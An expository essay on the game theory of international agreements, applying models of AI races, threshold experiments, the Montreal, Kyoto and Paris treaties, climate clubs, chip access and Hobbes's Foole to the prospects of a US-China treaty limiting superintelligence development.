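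Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a gap in capability between the two states. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while one that pauses and wins has none. They express the cost of losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with their lower setting for uncertainty, their formulas give the following results:

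- below about 1.6, both states race;
- between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to;
- above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. In the equations, this uncertainty only reduces how much speed affects who wins, though Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

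When one state is ahead, the state behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader would win 80 percent of contests in which both made the same choice, it would pause if its rival did, almost regardless of how much harm it expected from a catastrophe. The rival would match a pause by the leader only if it put that harm above about 3.1. An agreement may therefore have to offer more to the state that is behind.

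Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. When the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. When it is high, unrestrained racing is not stable. In between, racing and "pacing" (keeping level with the safety threshold) are both stable, much as in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

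For one set of profit figures, the middle range covers hazard rates from 0.5 to 1 if safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. If safety advances at nine-tenths of that speed, the range is 0.1 to 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, mainly because a firm gives up less growth by waiting. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

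*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

These results agree partly because the models share the assumption that racing can cause a loss that falls on everyone. In all of them, restraint becomes possible if that loss is large enough. The models show what governments would have to believe for an agreement to work, but provide little evidence about whether they believe it.

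### Dilemma or distrust

People who expect AI to be decisive make some of the strongest arguments for treating the US-China race as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently. He thought any arms control arrangement would be "extremely unstable" because either side could gain so much from breakout, a rapid move from compliance to the forbidden capability.

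Hunter Ash, another critic of AI treaties, argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence offers no guide. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the view he is attacking, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. A state that discovered that its rival had secretly built one would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

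A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes this figure. Let *W* be the gain from winning and *D* the loss from catastrophe, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If a rival abstains, building it is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 percent if the loss is as large as the gain, 10 percent if the loss is nine times as large, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as large. Ash's figure is therefore about right for someone who thinks the loss from catastrophe is only as large as the gain from winning, but few governments would think that about their own country's destruction.

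Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the racers' own premises. They argue that if superintelligence could defeat any military, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and whoever controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. They therefore describe the race as an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

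They also describe a case in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. A treaty could change this decision if it brought the chance of China building one below 10 percent, so even an agreement that left some of that risk might be good enough.

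The essay and Katzke and Futerman seem right that a large enough shared danger removes the incentive to cheat on a rival known to be restrained. Ash's point about secrecy still matters, because being left behind could be much worse than the 0 in the earlier example. If it were worth −10, the second row would still be an assurance game, but each state would need to be about 83 percent confident of the other's restraint, instead of 43 percent. Fear of being left behind can therefore prevent an agreement even between states that would both keep it.

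A dilemma is more likely when states care mainly about their relative position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a payoff equal to its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and finds that countries then cut safety to the minimum. But the payoff includes no loss from catastrophe, so the model describes governments that are not thinking about the danger or consider it too distant to matter.

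Public statements do not show which description fits. Donald Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins". When Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development, China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). His essay had also urged the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so the ministry may have been objecting to his terms more than to a slowdown.

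In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States could start the race it fears. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. A government that races because it wrongly assumes it is in a prisoner's dilemma would see its rival's decision to race as proof that it had been right.

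### When there is no bargain to make

All of this assumes that both governments would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but a government may reasonably not share that preference. It may think the danger is small, or that restraint would delay new medicines and economic growth by years. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that a leader who expects to die of old age could live far longer if superintelligence arrived soon. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

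Suppose racing together is worth 8 to each state instead of 5, because both get the benefits of AI sooner, and *r* is only 0.02. A mutual race is then worth about 7.4 to each, more than the 6 from mutual restraint. If *q* is 0.01, racing is also each state's best choice, and game theorists call this situation Deadlock. Neither enforcement nor reassurance would help, since both states already have the outcome they prefer.

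A government can also accept that the danger is serious and still think a lead is worth the risk. Suppose the leader in the first row of the table could expect 9 of the 10 points available in a mutual race. Even with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would value racing at 6.1, slightly more than restraint. It would have no reason to sign an agreement between equals, however good the inspections were.

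*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game to show how risk can create a bargain where none existed. Two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round, and unsafe development is faster and pays more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same basic design, gives the speeds as 1.5 units of progress for unsafe development and 1 for safe. With no risk, the companies can expect 68 points each if both always choose unsafe development and 59 each if both always choose safe development.

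Unsafe choices also add to a company's risk of losing everything, and two companies that are always unsafe face the maximum risk. If that maximum exceeds about 13 percent, both would be better off being safe. This risk falls only on the company that makes the unsafe choices, whereas the AI catastrophe that most worries treaty advocates would also harm countries that had been careful.

The case against restraint is coherent, and nobody can refute it by pointing to a catastrophe that has not happened. But its two main claims are hard to reconcile, because the more decisive a superintelligence would be against other countries' armies, the worse it would be to lose control of one. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. If he is right, countries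 have less to gain from racing for a lead. A government that expects AI to bring great economic benefits with little danger would still be sensible to refuse a treaty.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives could be more dangerous than AGI itself, because states may misjudge one another. Miles Brundage replies that speed causes developers to cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, a slowdown that leaves each side unsure about the other could make war more likely, so an agreement would need to help the two sides learn more about each other as well as slow them down.

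An agreement has to begin with some shared concern. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that the threat of nuclear war became vivid enough for serious arms control only with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that leaders today have not seen the consequences of failing to agree as severe. Roussel and colleagues think concern about AI is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These signs of concern do not show that any government would give up a lead in AI because of it.

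### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Even governments that agree a catastrophe is possible may not know how far they can go before causing it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much this uncertainty matters in an experiment at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, with 400 students in groups of ten. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the students.

Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group, the first ten costing €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding, and then chose what to contribute. Ten groups played each of four versions:

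| What the students knew | Mean group contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 155.5 | All 10 groups avoided it |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77.2 | No group avoided it |
| Both uncertain | 79.9 | No group avoided it |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, while uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of students contributed at least what they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, most contributed less than their pledge. In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, a single student had contributed far less than promised.

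The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips, a student who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €15 and the small return on the missing chips. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, a theoretical paper on such thresholds, Barrett writes that in this situation "nature herself enforces an agreement". The students were playing an assurance game, and talking was enough to reassure them.

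When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip. With the €0.05 return, the chip is worth €0.20 to that student and €2 to the whole group, but it costs €1. The students therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, because the group gains from each chip but the student who buys it loses money on average.

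The theory also predicts that cooperation in these experiments can survive only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than about 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students. When the threshold was between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups avoided catastrophe for certain and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of doing so. When it was between 140 and 160, no group avoided it. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of the first study so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, but the three intermediate versions are new evidence.

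These findings are discouraging for AI governance. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, or whether there is a sharp threshold. Each step in development can seem to add only a little risk while bringing a definite gain to whoever takes it. Better testing of AI systems might reduce the uncertainty, but a modest improvement may change nothing. In the experiments, narrowing the threshold's possible range from 100 chips to 20 still left every group on the wrong side of it.

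Cooperation can survive more uncertainty about the threshold when the potential loss is larger. In the first experiment, a loss of €95 would have made full cooperation stable in theory, even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. Governments that regarded losing control of AI as vastly worse than falling behind might therefore restrain themselves without knowing where the danger begins. However, Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large, and the behavior of students playing once for a few euros is an imperfect guide to how governments would act.

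AI also differs from their game in how the danger arises. The students' contributions were added together, so a generous member could make up for a selfish one. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe, one state's restraint could not make up for another state going ahead with development.

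## Participation: why states join a treaty or stay out

States can leave an agreement, unlike the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, who could contribute as little as they liked but had to stay in their group. Participation is a state's decision to join an agreement or stay outside it, while compliance is a member's decision to do what the agreement requires. Harstad (2024) explains in *On International Cooperation* that when a state refuses to join, the others can scale back their efforts from the start. A member that cheats can expect the others to keep contributing until they notice, so getting members to comply may be harder than getting states to join.

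The main obstacle to participation is free riding, in which a state benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. No world government exists to stop this, so economists look for self-enforcing agreements, which each party finds it worthwhile to join and keep. In the early 1990s several economists, including Scott Barrett, calculated that surprisingly few countries would join such an agreement on pollution.

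### The coalition of three

Suppose ten identical states share an atmosphere. Each gains 1 from every unit of pollution that any of them prevents, and preventing *q* units costs a state *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Each state first decides on its own whether to join an agreement. Members then choose how much pollution to prevent to maximise their joint gain after costs, while each outsider maximises its own.

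A state acting alone abates 1 unit, because abating more would cost it more than it gains. In a treaty with *m* members, a unit abated by any of them is worth *m* to the group, so each member abates *m* units.

| Members | Abatement by each member | Total abatement | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (each state) | 10 | 9.5 (each state) | – |
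| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

A state that leaves a coalition of *m* cuts its own abatement from *m* to 1, and each of the *m* − 1 remaining members cuts by 1 because the group is now smaller. Total abatement falls by 2(*m* − 1), and the state loses the same amount in benefits. It saves (*m*² − 1)/2, or (*m* − 1)(*m* + 1)/2, in costs. The state therefore gains by leaving when (*m* + 1)/2 is greater than 2, which means when *m* is greater than 3.

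With three members, each is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, and economists usually assume that it stays. Total abatement is then 16, compared with 10 without an agreement and 100 with full cooperation. The seven outsiders get 15.5 each and the members only 11.5, so every state would prefer the others to form the coalition. (A member that stayed in but secretly abated only 1 unit would get 13.5.)

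Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, use the same payoffs and calculate what share of the possible gain from cooperation the three members achieve. The share is about 12 percent with ten states, and their formula gives about 0.1 percent with 100. Harstad shows that the size of the coalition does not depend on how harmful the pollution is or how much abatement costs. Greater harm raises the value of joining and of free riding in the same proportion.

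### What the result depends on

Many real treaties have far more than three members, so at least one of the model's assumptions must often be wrong. One assumption is that the marginal cost of abatement (the cost of cutting one more unit) rises in a straight line. Karp and Simon prove that the limit of three holds whenever marginal cost rises at a steady or increasing rate. If it flattens out at higher levels of abatement, for instance because a new technology makes deep cuts cheaper, a coalition of any size can be stable. For all ten states in the example to stay in the treaty, marginal cost beyond the ninth unit would have to rise at no more than one sixty-fourth of its former rate, which would take something close to a technological breakthrough.

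The model also assumes that when one member leaves, the others stay. Harstad describes versions in which farsighted governments expect one departure to trigger more. A member of a coalition of five would then stay, knowing that a coalition of four would shrink to three. If states can leave but not return, the stable sizes are 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. Eight of the ten states in the example could stay together, raising total abatement to 66. In Harstad's work with Marco Battaglini, large coalitions form for a different reason. If a state stays out, the others sign only a short-term agreement and invest less in clean technology while they wait, which also hurts the absent state.

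Treaty-makers can try to create such expectations with a minimum participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only once enough states have ratified it. If all ten states had to join, a state that refused would end up with 9.5 instead of 50, so none would refuse. But the threat to abandon the treaty is hard to believe. If one state held out, the other nine could get 41.5 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause.

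A demanding threshold also gives bargaining power to whoever is needed to reach it. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that had produced 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, the others could not reach this threshold without Russia. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Canada and Japan worried that industry would move to countries without emissions limits, and insisted on generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. An overly strict threshold can also block a treaty indefinitely, as the 44-state requirement has done to the nuclear test ban.

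### How the Montreal Protocol attracted members

The Montreal Protocol combined a minimum participation clause with other reasons to join. It originally aimed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. About two dozen countries signed at first, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The treaty could take effect only once at least 11 parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. It met that threshold in time to take effect on 1 January 1989.

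The strongest pressure to join came from trade restrictions. The Montreal Protocol bans members from trading the controlled chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members. Negotiators also planned to extend the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them, until experts found this impractical. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough. He thinks governments believed the threat because the ban would also protect members by keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

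In the ten-state example, suppose that trade between any two states is worth 5 to each of them and that members and outsiders may not trade. A sixth state that joins five members swaps four trading partners for five, gaining 5, but loses 7.5 by giving up its free ride, so it stays out. A seventh state that joins six members swaps three partners for six, gaining 15 and losing 12, so it joins. Members would therefore leave a coalition of six but stay in a coalition of seven, which the remaining states would also join. A clause that kept the treaty from taking effect until seven states had ratified it would let states sign without fear of being stuck in a group that was too small.

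Developing countries also received money and time. They had to reach the same final limits as rich countries, but on a later schedule. From 1990 a Multilateral Fund, financed by rich countries, paid their costs of complying. Contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007, and members agreed to add another $695 million at a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). (Whether such payments are fair is a separate question.)

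India's case suggests that the pressure and the payments worked together. The country had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first resisted joining. It joined in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and the Fund offered to help pay for a phase-out, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

The treaty also let its members start with modest cuts and deepen them later. Members tighten limits on chemicals already covered through an "adjustment", which they try to agree by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, as long as most developing countries and most developed countries are in favor. An adjustment binds every member without further ratification, so a reluctant state cannot stay in the treaty and ignore the tighter limit. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the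 states that ratify it. By 1998 members had adjusted and amended the treaty seven times, and it was clear that they would protect the ozone layer.

Chemical companies were another reason for the treaty's success. DuPont was the leading US manufacturer of CFCs, but its patents had expired and its CFC profits were no longer large. It had researched substitutes and stood to make money if governments created a market for them. The industry still opposed the treaty until the day of signing, according to Stephen Andersen, who worked on it for the US Environmental Protection Agency. At an event on alternatives just before the signing, company representatives had little to offer. Once the treaty existed, they found they could do much more than they had expected.

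*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole. If present policies continue, WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but scientists at NASA and at NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex (NOAA 2026). They estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the levels of ozone-depleting substances seen in 2000.

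In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members extended the treaty to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. WMO counts 164 parties to the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape and that production would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions were much higher than those assumptions implied. These emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

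### Why Montreal may be a poor model

Most people agree that the Montreal Protocol worked, but they disagree about why. Barrett emphasises its incentives, especially the trade restrictions and the Fund. The political scientist Jessica Green considers corporate power more important. In her view, climate negotiations have stalled mainly because fossil fuel companies have captured domestic politics, while Montreal succeeded largely because the chemical industry came to support it.

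These explanations are compatible, since they apply to different countries. DuPont's interests help explain why the United States wanted a strong treaty. India had no such company and joined after the trade rules and payments changed its incentives. Andersen's account also suggests that the treaty created much of the support that Green considers decisive. It is harder to say how far rich countries would have cut CFCs without a treaty, because the cuts brought them large benefits at modest cost.

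Barrett calls the Montreal Protocol's starting conditions "unusually favourable". Ozone depletion harms every country, whereas gradual climate change may benefit some. CFCs had fairly few uses, while fossil fuels power the whole economy. The firms that made CFCs were the best placed to make their replacements, but nobody knows whether oil companies would have a similar advantage in renewable energy. A climate treaty could copy Montreal's rules and still lack these advantages.

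### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol was a deep and narrow treaty that set legally binding emissions limits for only 37 countries. Industrialised countries had to cut emissions by about 5 percent on average between 2008 and 2012, while developing countries had no limits. Russia and other former communist countries received allowances far above their emissions, which had collapsed with their economies. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada, whose emissions in 2005 were about 30 percent above its target, withdrew in 2011. The treaty did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

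The Paris Agreement is broad and shallow. Nearly every country joined, but each chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. Harstad argues that modest agreements like this can achieve more than ambitious ones. If the members of the ten-state agreement give one another's gains only two-ninths of the weight they give their own, each abates 3 units. This reduces the appeal of free riding enough that all ten are willing to stay. Total abatement is 30, nearly twice the total under the ambitious coalition of three, though still far below 100.

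Harstad thinks this helps explain why governments moved from Kyoto's approach to Paris's. As emerging economies grew, it became more important to include them, and some of Kyoto's members were no longer willing to accept binding limits. His explanation fits the history, but as he acknowledges, Kyoto and Paris are only two data points. His calculation of the benefit also assumes that countries keep their pledges.

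Barrett and Dannenberg tested that assumption shortly before the Paris Agreement, in a game that resembled their earlier one with an uncertain threshold. Players agreed on a collective goal and made individual pledges, and in some versions they also reviewed one another's pledges. Review led them to set higher goals and promise more. But most contributed less than they had promised, and players with a review gave barely more than players without one, according to Inside Climate News. Governments care more about their reputations than students in a one-off experiment do, so the game may understate the effect of review. Still, the result is a reason not to treat ambitious pledges as evidence of future cuts.

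The record of the Paris Agreement is mixed. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to a draft in UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) from the UN climate talks in Antalya. The draft gives expected warming of about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the agreement. Cheaper renewable energy probably explains part of this improvement. Warming of 2.6°C would still be far above the agreement's goal, which is to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. The Antalya talks ended in November without agreement on a proposed "pact" (Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026)).

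The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice under Donald Trump, most recently in January 2026, when he also ordered a withdrawal from the UN climate convention on which the agreement rests. Under the agreement, the only consequence of leaving was damage to the country's reputation. A treaty that attracts many states by requiring little of them can therefore still lose members when a government objects even to those modest requirements.

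### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed making it costly for countries to stay out of a climate agreement. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he described a group of countries that would agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

Nordhaus modelled 15 countries and regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10 percent on imports from non-members. Without a tariff, no club that made substantial emissions cuts was stable. At $12.50 or $25 a ton, tariffs of a few percent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region. A small penalty can support a moderate agreement, but a more demanding one needs a larger penalty.

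The tariff would apply to all goods because its purpose is to make countries join. A border charge based on the emissions from making each product, like the one the European Union applies to some imports, mainly protects domestic firms from competitors that pay no carbon price. It may encourage other countries to act, but it leaves them much of the advantage of free riding.

Barrett had raised several problems with blunt trade penalties before Nordhaus published his model. A threat must be severe to work, but governments are less likely to carry out a severe threat, since tariffs also hurt their own consumers. Countries outside the club may question its members' right to decide what everyone else should do. If they consider the terms unfair, they may retaliate and start a trade war. The Montreal Protocol's members largely avoided these problems because they restricted trade only in the chemicals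 they were phasing out and in products containing them, and paid poorer countries to join.

### Access to chips as a reason to join an AI treaty

A coalition of three states looks less discouraging for AI than for climate change, because very few states can develop the most capable systems. If only three states mattered, a coalition of three could include them all. But it matters more for AI that the right states join, because the members' restraint could not make up for a state outside the coalition building a superintelligence that no one controls.

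Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* warns that an AI treaty could repeat Kyoto's problem if the biggest contributors to the risk refuse to sign, but suggests that a broad agreement could still have symbolic value. Such an agreement would do little to limit frontier development, because most states have no frontier developers and could promise restraint without giving anything up. The first priority would be to get the United States and China to join. Other states would be needed mainly to keep developers from moving to countries without limits.

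Access to advanced chips, which developers need in very large numbers to train frontier models, could give states a reason to join. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. These companies' home governments could offer reliable access to chips to any state that accepted the treaty's limits and deny it to any that refused. As with Montreal's trade ban, they would have a reason to carry out the threat, since withholding chips would also slow the outsider's AI development.

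American export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips, but they include no offer to restore that access if China accepts limits on AI. A club would have to add that offer and make it believable to a Chinese government that sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back.

In the first row of the table of racing payoffs in the previous section, a state gets 8.5 by racing against a restrained rival and 6 from mutual restraint. It gains 2.5 by staying out, so it would join only if staying out meant losing a benefit worth more than that. Losing access to foreign chips would be enough if that access were worth 4. But if the state could replace half of that value with its own chips, it would lose only 2 and would stay out.

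China is trying to build its own supply of AI chips. Huawei designs them, Chinese factories make them without ASML's most advanced machines, and Chinese developers use them. These chips are less efficient than the best foreign ones, and China makes fewer of them, so foreign supply is still valuable. However, the threat of losing that supply gives China a strong reason to invest in its own industry. The club benefit of access to foreign chips will probably shrink as Chinese factories catch up, so an offer of access would be worth more to China now than later.

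Montreal's Multilateral Fund paid for substitutes for CFCs, but a club that supplied AI chips would be giving its members the equipment needed for a breakout. It would therefore have to track the chips and monitor how members used them. Companies might also resist more than DuPont did, because a firm that has to stop developing more capable general systems has no obvious replacement to sell. Specialised AI for medicine or engineering might serve some of its customers, but it would not offer a government the same strategic advantage.

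Downloadable models also weaken the club. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch. A state outside the club could therefore get many of AI's benefits without accepting any limits, especially since Chinese companies publish some of the strongest downloadable models. The club could keep future models from such states only if all the leading developers' home states joined and agreed to restrict publication.

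A state can download published models, but it needs chips for its own large-scale training if it wants to move beyond them. Denying chips would therefore put real pressure on a government that hoped to lead in AI, and much less on one content to follow a few months behind.

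## Compliance: why states keep their promises or break them

A state that has joined a treaty must keep deciding whether to do what it promised. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that promises cannot hold back ambition, greed and anger unless people fear a power that can punish them: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". States have no such power above them, yet many of their treaties last for decades.

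### The Foole's question

Hobbes has a character he calls the Foole argue for breaking promises. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but he asks why anyone should keep a covenant when they would gain by breaking it, above all when the gain would put them beyond "the power of other men". One of his examples is a person who seizes a kingdom.

Hobbes limits his reply to cases in which one party has already done its part or some power can compel performance. If two parties only exchange promises and nobody can enforce them, he thinks any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. When a covenant does bind, he argues that breaking it is unreasonable even if it turns out well, because the gamble was reckless whether or not it succeeded. Nobody can survive for long in a state of war without allies. People who show that they will deceive their allies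 can join a group only if its members misjudge them, and they cannot count on that mistake lasting. An attempt to seize a kingdom will probably fail, and if it succeeds, others learn to do the same.

In Leviathan, Hobbes's Foole claims that breaking a promise is reasonable when the breaker benefits. Hobbes replies that a known promise-breaker can't count on others to accept him as an ally. This reply works well for most treaties, since even a great power wants partners for its next agreement. It works less well if the breach can stay secret. It also fails against the Foole's own example, seizing a throne by rebellion, if the attempt is likely to succeed, because Hobbes argued only that nobody could reasonably expect success.

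### Repeated dealings in place of a sword

Game theorists later made much the same argument mathematically. If two states expect to deal with each other indefinitely, each can punish a breach by ending its own cooperation. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, this repeated prisoner's dilemma has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s.

Suppose that each year two states receive the payoffs in the first row of the earlier racing table. Each state complies until it discovers cheating, then races forever. Each gets 6 while both comply. A state that secretly cheats gets 8.5, and after the treaty collapses each gets 2.5. These payoffs treat the risk of catastrophe as a yearly loss, although a real catastrophe might end the game.

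The discount factor, *δ*, measures how much a state values next year's payoff compared with this year's. At 0.95, a payoff of 100 next year is worth 95 now. If the partner discovers cheating after one year, the cheater gains 2.5 in the first year and loses 3.5 in every later year, compared with complying. Compliance is worth 6/(1 − *δ*) in total and cheating is worth 8.5 + 2.5*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so complying is at least as good when *δ* is at least 2.5/6, or about 0.42. If discovery takes *n* years, *δⁿ* must be at least 2.5/6. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which a state keeps the treaty, and the equivalent yearly interest rate.

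| Years until discovery | Minimum discount factor | Equivalent interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 140% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 9% |

Almost any government is patient enough to comply if its partner would discover cheating within a year. But leaders may not expect to be in office when the punishment comes. Suppose a leader values next year's benefits at 95 percent of this year's, sees a 20 percent chance each year of losing power, and does not care what happens after that. The leader's effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. This leader would keep the treaty if inspectors needed one year to find cheating, but break it if they needed five.

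The victim's threat to race forever is also hard to believe, because carrying it out would cut the victim's own payoff from 6 to 2.5, so it would gain by forgiving the cheater. A shorter punishment is more credible and may be enough. With a discount factor of 0.95, one year of racing outweighs the gain from cheating that the partner discovers after one year, and five years of racing is enough if discovery takes five years.

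More demanding treaties make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger punishments. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, calculated this for two countries that would each charge 100 percent tariffs without an agreement, again with a discount factor of 0.95. Two periods of punishment can support a 5 percent cut in tariffs, but even endless punishment can support a cut of only about 37 percent. Governments that want a deeper agreement than their threats can support have to make cheating less attractive in some other way. Harstad's example is investing in renewable energy, which leaves a country with less to gain from burning fossil fuels.

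### When cheating wins for good

All of these punishments work only if the victim can still carry them out after the breach, so the Foole's argument is strongest when a single breach removes that ability.

Suppose a year of secret cheating has a probability *w* of winning a decisive, permanent lead, worth 8.5 in every later year. Otherwise the treaty collapses as before. A state now complies only if *δ*(1 − *w*) is at least 0.42. If *w* is above about 58 percent, even a state that values the distant future as much as the present will cheat.

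Once both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, neither could easily have gained a decisive advantage by secretly breaking an arms control agreement. If the Soviet Union had secretly built a hundred extra missiles, the United States would still have had thousands of warheads to respond with. A superintelligence might be different if it could disable a rival's weapons within months. The danger of losing control of it makes such a lead less valuable, but a government that doubts the danger will disregard it.

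An AI treaty would be easier to enforce if it stopped development well short of the point at which a lead becomes decisive, because a cheater would still be far from that point when the others found out. A treaty that let every party come within weeks of a decisive lead would work only if cheating were detected almost immediately.

### Mistakes or temptation

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that a breach is often not the calculated choice that the repeated game assumes. Governments have limited time to reconsider old decisions, and officials usually follow a rule once their state has adopted it. States also help write the treaties they join, so the terms partly reflect their interests. Negotiations can also change what a government thinks its interests are.

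On this view, states mostly fail to comply because a treaty is ambiguous, because they lack the money or skill to carry it out, or because social and economic conditions change. The remedies are to settle disputes over what the treaty means, give technical and financial help, and make each state's conduct more visible. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions were too costly, too hard to organise and too uncertain in their effects to be of much use.

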